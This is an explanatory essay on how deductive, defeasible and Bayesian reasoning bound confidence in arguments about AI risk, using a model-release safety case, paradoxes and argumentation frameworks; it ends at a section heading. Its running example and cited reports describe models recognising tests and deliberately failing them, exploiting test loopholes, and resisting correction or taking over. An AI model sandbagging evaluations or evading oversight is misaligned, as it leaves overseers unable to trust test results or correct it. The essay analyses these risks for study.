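# Deductive, defeasible and Bayesian reasoning from uncertain premises about AI risk

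## Three ways in which premises can support a conclusion about AI risk

Some arguments about the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) conclude that a certain kind of AI would be dangerous, for instance because it would escape human control or help someone build a biological weapon. Others conclude that a particular system is safe enough to use or release. Both rely on premises that nobody has fully tested, such as claims about how future systems will behave, or about whether a test would have detected a dangerous ability if the system had one. Logic and probability theory offer three accounts of how strongly such premises can support a conclusion: deductive, defeasible and Bayesian.

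### Arguments towards danger and towards safety

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sketches the best-known argument that AI is dangerous. It starts from the difficulty of specifying exactly what people want an AI system to do. Whatever the system's final goal, intermediate goals such as staying switched on and gathering resources will help achieve it, so a system with the wrong goal is likely to resist correction. The argument also assumes that AI can improve its own intelligence until it far surpasses ours, in which case people who notice the mistake will probably be unable to undo it. Every step is a claim about the world, and the last ones concern machines that do not exist yet.

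In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Paul Christiano, head of safety at the US government's main AI agency from 2024 to 2026, says the chance of an AI takeover would be "something like a coin flip" if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He hopes the world will do better than that, but he still thinks the risk is exceptionally high under realistic policies. Quoting the coin-flip estimate without its condition therefore misrepresents his claim.

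In the other direction, a developer might argue that its system cannot do serious harm. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) collects patterns for such arguments (a safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting). One example rests on the claim that a system is incapable of serious harm however anyone modifies or uses it. Another allows for a system that has this ability, but relies on the premises that controls keep the system from using it, that nobody will modify the system so that it can, and that nobody will steal its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. The evidence comes from inspecting mechanisms, from evaluations and from red-team testing, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. Testing the model can't show whether somebody will steal its weights, so at least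 that premise needs other support.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that pre-release test results do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the world. It also finds that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in tests, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. These findings weaken arguments for safety. Arguments for danger also have weaknesses, because the evidence is robust for some risks, such as cybersecurity vulnerabilities, but consists largely of modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theory for risks from future capabilities.

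Waiting for better evidence also has risks. Governments that act early may adopt useless or harmful measures, but those that wait may leave people exposed. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". A United Nations scientific panel reached much the same view in July 2026, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The two bodies are not wholly independent, because Yoshua Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other.

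Bengio added, on the panel's behalf, that science cannot currently guarantee that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. The lack of a guarantee does not show that harm will occur, or even that it is probable. Similarly, Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Failing to rule this out may well be reason enough for a safeguard, but it does not show that the models would help.

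### Valid and sound arguments

Stanford University's *Validity and Invalidity, Soundness and Unsoundness* defines a premise as a statement that someone offers as evidence for a conclusion. In "it is raining, so the ground is wet", the premise is that it is raining.

An argument is valid if its premises cannot all be true while its conclusion is false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives this example: all toasters are made of gold, everything made of gold is a time-travel device, so all toasters are time-travel devices. The premises and conclusion are false, but the argument is valid because if the premises were true, the conclusion would have to be true as well. An argument is sound if it is valid and all its premises are true. "All tigers are mammals, all mammals are animals, so all tigers are animals" is sound.

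People can usually check whether an argument is valid from its form alone. Checking whether it is sound also requires knowledge of the world, and even a reference work can get it wrong. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents as sound the argument that tigers have no scales because tigers are mammals and no mammals have scales. But pangolins are mammals with scales, so the argument is valid but unsound, even though its conclusion is true.

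That last possibility is important in disputes about AI. Refuting a premise in an argument that AI is dangerous removes one reason to expect a disaster but doesn't show that AI is safe, just as finding a flaw in a developer's safety argument doesn't show that the system is dangerous.

Once both sides agree that an argument is valid, they can still disagree about its premises. Swoboda and colleagues set out a popular objection to worrying about human extinction from AI as a valid argument (A; if A then B; so B). Talk of extinction has certain effects, including more hype and investment; if it has those effects, it distracts from the harms AI does today; therefore it distracts from those harms. Swoboda and colleagues dispute the first premise. Investment in generative AI did rise nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they find no evidence that talk of extinction caused the rise,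 and they think the arrival of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation.

So far the premises have been either true or false, but we may not be sure which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) gives the example of a person who reasons that if it rains tomorrow, she will get wet; it will rain tomorrow; so she will get wet. Doubt about the rain doesn't affect the argument's validity, but it will typically make the conclusion doubtful too, because validity guarantees only that the conclusion is true if the premises are.

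### Defeasible inference

Most everyday reasoning is not deductively valid, and this is not a flaw. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* calls an argument defeasible when it is rationally compelling but not deductively valid. Its premises support the conclusion, but they could be true even if the conclusion were false. In an example from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm, if something looks red to me, I may presume that it is red, until I learn that all the light in the room is red.

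A conclusion that follows deductively from some premises still follows when any others are added, but a defeasible conclusion may lose its support. Suppose a tester watches a model fail fifty hacking tasks and infers that it cannot hack. A colleague then discovers that the test software was blocking the model's commands. The model still failed all fifty tasks, but the failures no longer give much reason to think that it lacks the skill. Philosophers call such information a defeater.

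Some writers apply "defeasible" only to rules of thumb with exceptions, such as "birds fly". In a broader sense it also covers generalising from a sample, as when someone sees a thousand white swans and concludes that all swans are white. The broader sense suits AI testing, because testers generalise from a sample of tasks and conditions to many others.

With defeasible reasoning, the tester can work out what she may conclude for now and what would make her take it back. She can do this without deciding how strongly to believe the conclusion in the meantime, which requires numbers.

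### Credence, conditional probability and Bayes's rule

A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1 that obeys the rules of probability; a person who is 80% confident of rain has a credence of 0.8 in it. The rules require, among other things, that the credences in a claim and its negation add up to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* illustrates one traditional argument for this with a bettor whose credences are 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its negation. She would pay $75 for a bet that pays $100 if the claim is true, and $30 for a bet that pays $100 if it is false. If she buys both, she spends $105 and collects $100 whether the claim is true or false.

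Conditional probability is the probability of one thing given another. The probability of H given E is the probability that both are true, divided by the probability of E:

P(H | E) = P(H and E) / P(E)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) illustrates conditional probability with mortality figures. Of about 275 million Americans alive at the start of 2000, some 2.4 million died that year, so a randomly chosen American had a probability of about 0.009 of dying. About 16.6 million were 75 or older, and 1.36 million of those died, so the probability of dying given that age was about 0.082. The probability that someone was 75 or older, given that they died, was 0.57. People often confuse these two conditional probabilities. In AI testing, the same mistake would be to confuse the probability that a dangerous model fails a test with the probability that a model which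 failed the test is dangerous.

Bayes's rule connects the two:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

On the standard Bayesian view, a person who learns evidence E and nothing else should set her credence in a hypothesis H to her earlier credence in H given E. The rule is often easier to use with odds, the probability of a claim divided by the probability of its negation. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. For example, Americans who died in 2000 were about ten times as likely to be 75 or older as those who survived the year. Learning that an American was 75 or older therefore multiplies the odds that they died that year by about ten, from about 0.0088 to about 0.089, which is a probability of 0.082.

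Bayesian reasoning specifies how much a piece of evidence should change a credence, but the resulting credence also depends on the starting one. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 raises a credence of 0.5 to about 0.91, but raises a credence of 0.01 to only about 0.09. Two people who agree on the likelihood ratio of a test result can therefore still disagree, after seeing it, about whether the model is dangerous.

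### The release example

Suppose a developer wants to release a model but is worried about one dangerous capability, X, such as skill at breaking into computer networks. The developer has tested the model for X and argues as follows.

1. The model failed every task in the test of X. (Credence 0.99.)
2. If the model had X, it would have passed at least one task. (Credence 0.90.)
3. If the model lacks X, releasing it poses no unacceptable risk through X. (Credence 0.95.)

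So releasing the model poses no unacceptable risk through X.

The numbers are invented for illustration. The argument is valid. A model with X would have passed at least one test, and this one passed none, so it lacks X. The conclusion follows from that and the third premise. It is narrow, though, because the model might be dangerous in a way unrelated to X.

Each premise can fail. The first is nearly certain, but logging errors happen. The second fails if the model recognised the test and held back, or if the testers never found the instructions that would have brought out the ability. The third can fail after release, even though it looks almost trivial, because users might retrain the model or connect it to tools that give it the ability it lacked. This is a greater concern for a model whose weights anyone can download because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, nobody can recall such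 a model.

The developer could also use the test result without the valid argument. She could infer defeasibly that the model lacks X because it failed every task, and withdraw the inference if somebody finds a fault in the test. Or she could treat the failures as Bayesian evidence. She would then need two numbers that the three premises don't contain: her credence before the test that the model had X, and the probability that a model without X would fail every task.

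However she reasons, she has three questions to answer. How confident should she be in the conclusion if her confidence in the premises is 0.99, 0.90 and 0.95? What should she do with the model until someone properly tests the second and third premises? When one of them passes or fails a test, which of her other beliefs and decisions have to change?

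## What a valid argument guarantees when its premises are uncertain

The developer in the release example has credences of 0.99, 0.90 and 0.95 in her three premises. Because her argument is valid, these credences limit how doubtful its conclusion can be. A claim's uncertainty is one minus the credence in it, and the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion cannot exceed the sum of the uncertainties of its premises. *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences* (Adams and Levine, 1975) starts from this theorem.

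### The theorem and its proof

Suppose that premises A1, A2, ..., An together entail a conclusion C, and write U for uncertainty. Then:

U(C) ≤ U(A1) + U(A2) + ... + U(An)

Since the argument is valid, the conclusion C can be false only if at least one premise is false, so the probability that C is false is at most the probability that at least one premise is false. That probability is at most the sum of the premises' separate probabilities of being false, because the sum includes every case in which a premise is false and counts a case more than once if several premises are false in it.

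Adams and Levine credit the proof to papers by Adams (1965) and the philosopher Patrick Suppes (1966). They call the arguments "deductively sound", but the theorem requires only validity.

In *The Logic of Uncertainty* (1995), the philosopher Dorothy Edgington describes a student who reads on a notice board that either Dullard or Bright will give the logic lecture. He then meets Bright hurrying away, who tells him he isn't lecturing, so he concludes that Dullard will lecture and goes to the pub. The notice might be wrong, and Bright might have been lying. But if the student is 99% sure of each premise, he has to be at least 98% sure of his conclusion.

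To show why, she puts two broken matches, 0.9 and 0.8 long, lengthwise into a matchbox of length 1. Together they measure 1.7, so they must overlap by at least 0.7. If the lengths stand for the credences in two premises, the overlap is the credence that both are true. A conclusion that follows from both premises must be at least that probable.

### The floor and the ceiling in the release example

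To apply the theorem to the release example, we have to decide what "if" means in the example's second and third premises. Logicians often read "if A then B" as the material conditional, which is false only when A is true and B is false.

| Premise | When it is false | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The model failed every task in the test of X. | The model passed at least one task. | 0.01 |
| 2. If the model had X, it would have passed at least one task. | The model has X and passed no task. | 0.10 |
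| 3. If the model lacks X, releasing it poses no unacceptable risk through X. | The model lacks X, and releasing it poses such a risk anyway. | 0.05 |

The uncertainties add up to 0.16, so the developer's credence in the conclusion must be at least 0.84. If she is only 70% confident that release is acceptable, her beliefs are inconsistent, and she must become more confident of the conclusion or less confident of a premise.

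The credence is exactly 0.84 if no two premises fail together and release is dangerous whenever one of them fails. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this worst case is always possible when the premises are consistent and the conclusion needs every one of them. It is plausible here, since a model that has X and passed no task may well be dangerous to release.

There is also a ceiling. Whenever premise 3 is false, the conclusion is false too, because release then poses an unacceptable risk. This has a probability of 0.05, so the credence in the conclusion cannot be higher than 0.95. *Belief Maintenance in Bayesian Networks* (2013) gives the general rule for an argument from A and "if A then B" to B, which logicians call modus ponens. The rule comes from the computer scientist Nils Nilsson:

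P(A) + P(if A then B) − 1 ≤ P(B) ≤ P(if A then B)

In the release example, premises 1 and 2 guarantee a credence of at least 0.89 that the model lacks X. Applying Nilsson's rule to that figure and premise 3's credence of 0.95 gives the conclusion a lower bound of 0.89 + 0.95 − 1 = 0.84 and an upper bound of 0.95.

Both bounds can matter to a decision. If company policy requires a credence of 0.80 before release, the floor is high enough. If it requires 0.97, the developer can stop checking the test, because she will not reach 0.97 without becoming more confident of premise 3. If it requires 0.90, the three credences do not determine whether she meets the requirement.

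Many people would instead multiply the credences, which gives 0.99 × 0.90 × 0.95, or about 0.846. This is the probability that all three premises are true if they are independent, meaning that learning whether some are true would not change the probability of the others. These three cannot be independent, because premise 2 can fail only if the model has X and premise 3 only if it lacks X. They therefore never fail together, whereas independence would give that a probability of 0.005. The error is small, since the true probability that all three hold is between 0.84 and 0.85. Even if the premises were independent, 0.846 would be only a lower bound on the conclusion's probability, because the conclusion can be true when a premise is false.

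### Many premises, and the lottery and preface paradoxes

Longer arguments guarantee less. Ten premises with a credence of 0.95 each guarantee only that the conclusion has a probability of at least 0.50, and twenty guarantee nothing, because their uncertainties of 0.05 each add up to 1. If the premises are independent, the probability that they are all true falls more slowly, to about 0.60 for ten and 0.36 for twenty.

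The number of premises in an argument depends partly on how its author writes it down. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith notes that people may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability. If so, splitting an argument into more premises will make its conclusion look less likely. But he warns that using very few premises can hide how many things have to be true together. Someone who gives 0.95 to a premise that bundles ten independent and equally likely claims is committed to a credence of about 0.995 in each. She may be less confident than that once she sees the claims listed separately.

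The lottery paradox is an extreme case of this. Henry Kyburg published it in 1961, and *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes* (Makinson, 2012) quotes a later version. In a fair lottery with a million tickets and one prize, the probability that any given ticket will lose is 0.999999. That seems high enough to accept that ticket 7 will lose, and the same goes for every other ticket. But anyone who accepts all million claims and whatever follows from them must also accept that no ticket will win, although she knows that one will.

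The argument is still valid, and the result is consistent with the theorem. Each of the million premises has an uncertainty of one in a million, so the uncertainties add up to 1 and the theorem guarantees only that the conclusion's probability is at least 0. Its actual probability is 0. Multiplying the million probabilities as if the tickets were independent would give about 0.37, even though the conclusion is certainly false.

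David Makinson came upon the preface paradox in 1964, as a graduate student, while reading a textbook whose author acknowledged in the preface that it must still contain errors. The author presumably believed each statement in the book, yet also believed that at least one was false. If a book contains 300 independent statements and its author has a credence of 0.99 in each, the uncertainties add up to 3. Once they reach 1, validity no longer guarantees that the conclusion has a probability above zero. The probability that this book is free of errors is about 5%, so its author is right to expect a mistake while believing each statement.

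Kyburg concluded that a person who accepts two claims need not always accept their conjunction, and he called the habit of always conjoining them "conjunctivitis". Makinson concluded that it can be rational to hold beliefs that cannot all be true, and he regards the two conclusions as complementary. Kyburg rejected the alternative of believing only what is certain, which would rule out believing that ticket 7 will lose, because it would leave us with almost no beliefs about the world.

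The preface paradox is less troubling if belief comes in degrees. Edgington observes that we can then explain why combining two beliefs is nearly always harmless but combining many is not, because each step may add a little uncertainty. A long argument for the safety of an AI system resembles the book in the paradox. A reviewer may be right to approve each of several hundred claims and still expect one of them to be false. If the conclusion depends on all of them, her approval of each one gives little reason to accept it.

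### When "if" expresses a conditional probability

The material reading gives odd results when the if-part is improbable. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025) discusses a two-premise argument that AI systems will become extremely powerful, that if they do, they will destroy humanity, and therefore that they will destroy humanity. Suppose a sceptic gives the first premise a credence of 0.1 and thinks extremely powerful AI would have a 20% chance of destroying humanity. Her credence that AI will become extremely powerful and spare us is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so her credence in the second premise, read materially, is 0.92. That figure is high mostly because she expects AI not to become extremely powerful, even though she thinks such AI would probably not destroy humanity.

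Sanfilippo, Pfeifer and Gilio (2017), in *A Generalized Probabilistic Version of Modus Ponens*, point to philosophical and psychological arguments that a conditional probability represents an ordinary "if" better. On that reading, the sceptic's number for the second premise is 0.2, and the bounds for modus ponens are:

P(A)P(B | A) ≤ P(B) ≤ P(A)P(B | A) + 1 − P(A)

B can be true together with A or without it. The probability that both are true is P(A)P(B | A), which gives the lower bound. The premises contain no information about how likely B is if A is false, so that case may add anything from 0 to 1 − P(A). (The introduction to the paper has a misprint here, with 1 − P(B | A) as the last term.)

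For the sceptic, these bounds are 0.02 and 0.92. Nilsson's rule gives the same bounds if she uses 0.92 as her credence in the material conditional, so either reading works as long as her credence matches the reading. She could not, for example, give the material conditional a credence of 0.2, because it is true whenever AI does not become extremely powerful, and she is 90% sure that AI will not.

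The choice matters less in the release example. Suppose the developer's credence that the model lacks X is 0.89, and 0.95 is the probability that release is acceptable given that the model lacks X. The credence in the conclusion then lies between about 0.846 and 0.956, instead of between 0.84 and 0.95.

### Refuted arguments and refuted conclusions

Suppose the developer finds signs that the model recognised the test and held back. Her credence that a model with X would have passed something, read as a material conditional, falls from 0.90 to 0.20. The lower bound on her credence in the conclusion drops from 0.84 to 0.14, but the upper bound is still 0.95. Her argument no longer gives her much reason to release the model, but the model could still be harmless for a reason the premises don't mention, perhaps because every network it could target is already well defended. To conclude that release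 is dangerous, she would need further premises about what the model can do and what would happen if people used it.

The same applies to arguments for danger. Carlsmith treats the probability he gets from his premises as a lower bound on the risk of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070, because such a catastrophe could happen even if some of the premises are false. Refuting one premise may lower the probability a good deal, but need not bring it near zero.

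Refuting a premise also refutes the conclusion if the conclusion cannot be true without that premise. The first premise of Cappelen and colleagues' argument, that AI will become extremely powerful, is an example. They define "extremely powerful" AI as AI with the kind of capabilities required to threaten humanity's survival, so AI that never becomes extremely powerful will not destroy humanity. Given this definition, the sceptic's credence that AI will destroy humanity without becoming extremely powerful must be 0. Her credence that AI will destroy humanity is therefore exactly 0.02, instead of anywhere from 0.02 to 0.92.

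Refuting a conditional can mean proving it false or only giving a reason to doubt that its consequent follows. As a material conditional, premise 3 of the release example is false only if the model lacks X and release is dangerous anyway, so a critic who proves it false also proves the conclusion false. Critics usually show something weaker. For example, the fact that users could retrain the model to acquire X is a reason to lower the probability that release is acceptable given that the model lacks X. This reduces the support for release without showing that anyone will retrain the model.

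### Redundant premises

The sum of uncertainties includes every premise in full, even one the argument could do without. Suppose a developer claims that her model's weights are secure (credence 0.95), that a monitor will catch misuse (0.90), that a filter will block misuse (0.90) and that her staff are well trained (0.70). She concludes only that the weights are secure and that at least one of the monitor and the filter will work. The four uncertainties add up to 0.55, which would guarantee only that her credence in the conclusion is at least 0.45.

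That is far too pessimistic, because the conclusion does not depend on the claim about staff and needs only one of the claims about the monitor and the filter. Adams and Levine therefore give each premise a weight. They call a set of premises essential if the conclusion no longer follows without it. An essential set is minimal if no smaller set within it is also essential. A premise's weight is 1 divided by the size of the smallest minimal essential set that contains it, or 0 if there is no such set. The uncertainty of the conclusion cannot exceed the weighted sum of the premises' uncertainties.

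In this example, the claim about the weights forms an essential set by itself, so it counts in full. The claims about the monitor and the filter form an essential set together, so each counts half. The claim about staff is not counted. The weighted sum is 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.15, which guarantees a credence of at least 0.85.

A conclusion drawn from hundreds of doubtful premises can still be probable if it doesn't need all of them to be true. Adams and Levine imagine a survey that records 1,000 people as Democrats, with an uncertainty of 0.02 for each report. Because the uncertainties add up to 20, the reports don't guarantee any positive probability that all 1,000 people are Democrats. But they do support the claim that more than 900 are, which can fail only if at least 100 reports are false. The expected number of false reports is 20, so the probability that at least 100 are false cannot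 exceed 20/100, or 0.2, because otherwise the expected number would be higher than 20.

How much redundancy helps beyond that depends on whether the premises tend to fail together. If a monitor and a filter each have an uncertainty of 0.10, the guaranteed minimum credence that at least one will work is 0.90, the same as for either alone. If their failures are independent, the credence is 0.99. That increase depends entirely on the assumption of independence, which needs its own evidence because an unfamiliar kind of attack might defeat both. Cappelen and colleagues similarly describe four layers of protection for humanity, any one of which would be enough, and say that our prospects depend on both how reliable each layer is and whether the layers fail independently.

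Adams and Levine regard independence as an inductive assumption, and say that an argument that tacitly relies on it can be "deceptively deductive". In an example equivalent to one of theirs, there are ten records, and for each of the 45 possible pairs there is a report that both records concern the same person. Together the reports entail that all ten records concern one person. If each report has an uncertainty of 0.1, the uncertainty of the conclusion could be as high as 0.5. But if errors in the reports are independent and every way of grouping the records was equally likely beforehand, the uncertainty is at most 0.02, even if each report has only a two-in-three chance of being correct. People who feel sure of the conclusion are probably relying on these assumptions as much as on the logic.

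### What validity is good for

Even a weak guarantee can limit your credence in a conclusion, as two cases from Edgington show. If you think it 90% likely that Mary will get a higher mark than John, and 80% likely that John will get a higher mark than Sue, you must think it at least 70% likely that Mary will get a higher mark than Sue. Suppose instead that all three play each other at tennis, and that you think it 90% likely that Mary will beat John and 80% likely that John will beat Sue. You can then have any credence that Mary will beat Sue, because each of them could win one match. The first argument is valid and the second is not, so only the first limits your credence in its conclusion.

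Making an argument valid also requires stating its assumptions. "The model failed every task, so it is safe to release" is not valid. Adding premises 2 and 3 makes it valid, at least for risks through X, without adding any evidence. The added premises replace a vague doubt about the step from test results to safety with two specific doubts, about whether the test would have revealed X and whether a model without X is safe to release. Of the 16 percentage points of doubt in the release example, 10 come from premise 2, 5 from premise 3 and only 1 from the record of the test. Checking the record again could therefore raise the floor by at most one point, while better evidence about the test could raise it by up to ten. Such evidence might also change the developer's credence in the other premises, and Adams and Levine caution that fixed weights do not capture such side effects.

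Anyone can make an argument valid by adding the premise "if the other premises are true, so is the conclusion", but this is useless because all the doubt about the reasoning becomes doubt about that one premise. Making an argument valid by adding premises helps only if they are claims that people can examine separately.

Cappelen and colleagues give a valid argument with two premises, so anyone who thinks humanity will survive has to reject at least one. They use this to sort the possible replies into four "survival stories", in each of which a premise fails. Extremely powerful AI may never arrive, because the science proves too hard or humanity bans the research. If it does arrive, its goals may keep it from destroying us, or we may be able to detect and disable the systems that would. Each story has its own difficulty. A ban, for example, would need worldwide agreement, but every country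 would have reasons to want the benefits of advanced AI.

Cappelen and colleagues argue that this puts the burden of proof on sceptics, who must explain how humanity will survive. That is too strong if it means a sceptic must establish one of the stories. Someone whose credence in the conclusion is 0.05 needs doubts about the two premises that add up to at least 0.95, but she can spread those doubts over all four stories without being confident of any. She does have to decide how much doubt to assign to each story, and Cappelen and colleagues can then ask her how likely she thinks a worldwide ban is.

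## Defeasible inference and the kinds of defeater

Few testers would set out three premises, as the developer in the release example does. Most would reason that the model failed every test, so it lacks X. This inference isn't deductively valid, because a model with X might fail on purpose, but it is a reasonable defeasible one.

### How a new premise can remove a conclusion

Logicians call a kind of inference monotonic if adding premises never removes a conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the condition for any sets of premises Γ and Δ:

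If p follows from Γ, then p follows from Γ and Δ together.

Defeasible inference is non-monotonic, meaning that adding a premise can undo a conclusion, which cannot happen in a valid inference. For example, "the model lacks X" follows defeasibly from "the model failed every test", but not from "the model failed every test, and it recognised that they were tests".

The same discovery lowers the developer's confidence in her second premise in the release argument, but that argument is valid, so its conclusion still follows from its premises. In the defeasible argument, the discovery means that the premises no longer support the conclusion.

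The computer scientist Robert C. Moore described a kind of defeasible inference that closely resembles the reasoning in AI testing. I infer that I have no sister because I don't know of one, and I would know if I had one. The inference depends on the assumption that I would know, which is safe for most people. It is less safe to assume that testers would know if an AI model had a dangerous capability, because Bengio and colleagues found that such capabilities could go undetected.

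Non-monotonic reasoning should still meet a minimal requirement: if you add a conclusion to the premises you drew it from, the same conclusions should follow as before. A tester who has inferred that the model lacks X should be able to add that claim to their premises without gaining or losing any other conclusion. Some well-known systems of defeasible logic fail even this requirement.

### Rebutting, undercutting and undermining

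The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two kinds of defeater in 1970. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the conclusion is false. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the conclusion in the case at hand. Pollock (2001), in *Defeasible Reasoning with Variable Degrees of Justification*, counts Chisholm's red light as an undercutting defeater. Learning that a red light is shining on an object that looks red is no reason to think the object isn't red, because red objects look red in red light too.

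Later work added undermining defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a premise. Henry Prakken's ASPIC+ (2010), a formal system for building and comparing arguments, uses all three kinds. Each can defeat the inference "the model failed every test, so it lacks X":

| Defeater | Example | Effect on the inference |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | Someone has recorded the model breaking into a company's network. | There is now a reason to think that the model has X. |
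| Undercutting | The model recognised the tests. | The model did fail, but its failures are little reason to think that it lacks X. |
| Undermining | The scoring script recorded some successes as failures. | The model may not have failed every test. |

The tester needs to know which kind of defeater she has, because each requires a different response. If the scoring script was faulty, she can correct it and score the same answers again. If the model recognised the tests, rescoring its answers is pointless, and she needs tests that the model cannot tell from real use. If she has a recording of a break-in, she should investigate the recording and perhaps stop the release in the meantime.

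People can easily mistake an undercutting defeater for a rebutting one. A model without X may also recognise a test, and it will fail whether or not it tries. So the discovery that a model recognised its tests does not by itself show that it was hiding anything. (If recognising a test takes a general ability that also makes X more likely, the same discovery may be a weak rebutting defeater as well.)

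The opposite mistake is to ignore undercutting defeaters. Semantic inheritance networks, an early family of AI reasoning systems, could not represent them. If an elephant looked pink, such a system would infer that it was pink, and evidence that the observer's colour vision was unreliable would not cancel the inference. Only information about the elephant's actual colour could do that. A safety team that reasoned this way would keep believing that a model lacked X until somebody demonstrated that it had X.

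Pollock thought that rebutting and undercutting defeaters were the only possible kinds, but his disagreement with ASPIC+ is smaller than this suggests. According to Prakken and Horty, in *An appreciation of John Pollock's work on the computational study of argument*, he held that arguments start from known facts and that defeaters attack only defeasible inferences. On this view, "the model failed every test" is a defeasible inference from what the log contains, and a faulty scoring script undercuts it. ASPIC+ instead allows an argument to start from a premise that other arguments can attack directly. A separate name for attacks on premises is convenient for testers because a bad record and an unrevealing test need different fixes.

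According to the summary of ASPIC+ in *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (2026), a rebutting or undermining attack fails if the attacking argument is less preferred than its target. An anonymous claim that the model once broke into a network might therefore fail to defeat an inference from a thousand careful tests. An undercutting attack does not depend on preferences because, as *A General Account of Argumentation with Preferences* (2018) explains, people may use a defeasible rule only as long as no acceptable argument undercuts it.

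This is partly right, because a thousand failures are no better than ten if the model recognised every test. But it also means that weak evidence that the model recognised the tests can cancel the inference completely if nobody has an answer to it. Pollock's later systems avoid this by requiring a defeater of either kind to be at least as strong as what it attacks.

Preferring one argument to another requires a reason, and one widely accepted principle is that the more specific of two conflicting generalisations takes priority. Suppose most models that fail hacking tests cannot hack, but most models in one family that fail them can hack when given better tools. If a model from that family fails the tests, the tester should rely on the generalisation about the family. Pollock accepted the principle for statistical generalisations like these, but saw no reason to believe it holds for defeasible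 reasoning in general.

### Default rules

In 1980 the computer scientist Raymond Reiter proposed a way to write defeasible inferences as rules that a computer can apply. A default rule has three parts, called the prerequisite, the justification and the consequent. You may accept the consequent if you accept the prerequisite and the justification is consistent with everything else you accept, including what you have inferred from default rules. The inference from the tests becomes:

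- Prerequisite: the model failed every test.
- Justification: the model lacks X.
- Consequent: the model lacks X.

The term "justification" is misleading, because this part of the rule only has to be consistent with what you accept, and doesn't have to be a reason for anything. When it is identical to the consequent, as here, the rule is a normal default. The tester may conclude that the model lacks X unless something she accepts implies that it has X. Proof that the model broke into a network would therefore block the rule.

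Learning that the model recognised the tests would not block the default rule, because a model that recognised the tests may still lack X. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists this inability to represent undercutting defeaters among the weaknesses of default logic. The tester could handle this exception by changing the justification to "the model lacks X and did not recognise the tests", but she would have to change the rule again for every other exception. John Horty solves this by giving default rules weights and allowing reasoning about the weights. An undercutting defeater is then another default rule that lowers the weight of the original rule so far that nobody may apply it.

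Default rules can also conflict. Suppose an earlier version of the model had X, and a second default rule allows the tester to infer that the new version has X too. She can apply either rule, but not both, because each conclusion is inconsistent with the justification of the other rule. On the usual interpretation, default logic lets her choose either conclusion and believe whatever follows from it. This is a poor way to decide on a release, because a developer who wants to release the model can choose the more convenient conclusion. A more cautious version accepts only what follows whichever rule she applies, so it would leave open whether the new version has X.

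### Dung's procedure for accepting and rejecting arguments

Disputes about a test rarely end with one objection, because somebody may answer it and somebody else may find fault with the answer. Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, offers a general method for working out which arguments survive. It is meant to capture an old saying, "The one who has the last word laughs best". The method requires only a list of the arguments and of which ones attack which, regardless of what they are about.

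Dung defines several ways of choosing the survivors. The most cautious is the grounded extension, which Caminada (2008), in *A Gentle Introduction to Argumentation Semantics*, shows how to find step by step:

1. Accept every argument that has no attackers.
2. Reject every argument that an accepted argument attacks.
3. Accept every argument whose attackers you have all rejected.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes, and leave any remaining arguments undecided.

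Consider three arguments about the model in the release example:

- A: The model lacks X, because it failed every test.
- B: The model recognised the tests, so its failures are little reason to think that it lacks X.
- C: The evidence that the model recognised the tests was faulty.

Suppose the evidence for B was a log in which the model remarked that its task looked artificial, but an engineer has since found that the log came from a different model (C). B undercuts A, and C undermines B. Nothing attacks C, so we accept C and reject B. B was the only attacker of A, so we accept A. C is then said to have reinstated A.

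Dung expresses the same procedure as a function F. For any set S of arguments, F(S) contains every argument that S defends, meaning that some member of S attacks each of the argument's attackers. An argument without attackers needs no defence, so it belongs to F(S) whatever S is. Starting from the empty set:

F(∅) = {C}

F({C}) = {A, C}

F({A, C}) = {A, C}

The third line adds nothing new, so the grounded extension is {A, C}.

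The result depends on which arguments are on the list. With A alone, we accept A. Adding B makes us reject it, and adding C makes us accept it again. If somebody then showed that the engineer had misread the log's label, that would defeat C, so we would accept B and reject A again.

Caminada also describes the procedure as a debate. A proponent puts forward an argument, an opponent attacks it, the proponent attacks the opponent's argument, and so on. The proponent may not repeat an argument, and whoever has no move left loses. If each argument has finitely many attackers, an argument belongs to the grounded extension exactly when its proponent can win however the opponent plays. Here the developer puts forward A, a critic replies with B, the developer replies with C, and the critic has no move left.

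Pollock had a similar idea in 1979. He did not publish it until 1987 because, as he later wrote, "being ignorant of AI, I did not think anyone would be interested". Prakken and Horty report that Dung proved the two methods equivalent as long as no argument defeats itself. An argument would defeat itself if, for example, its only evidence was a model's statement that nothing the model says is reliable. Pollock thought we should reject such arguments and not let them defeat others. In the grounded extension, however, a self-defeating objection to A leaves A undecided unless another argument defeats the objection.

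### Loops, and what reinstatement takes for granted

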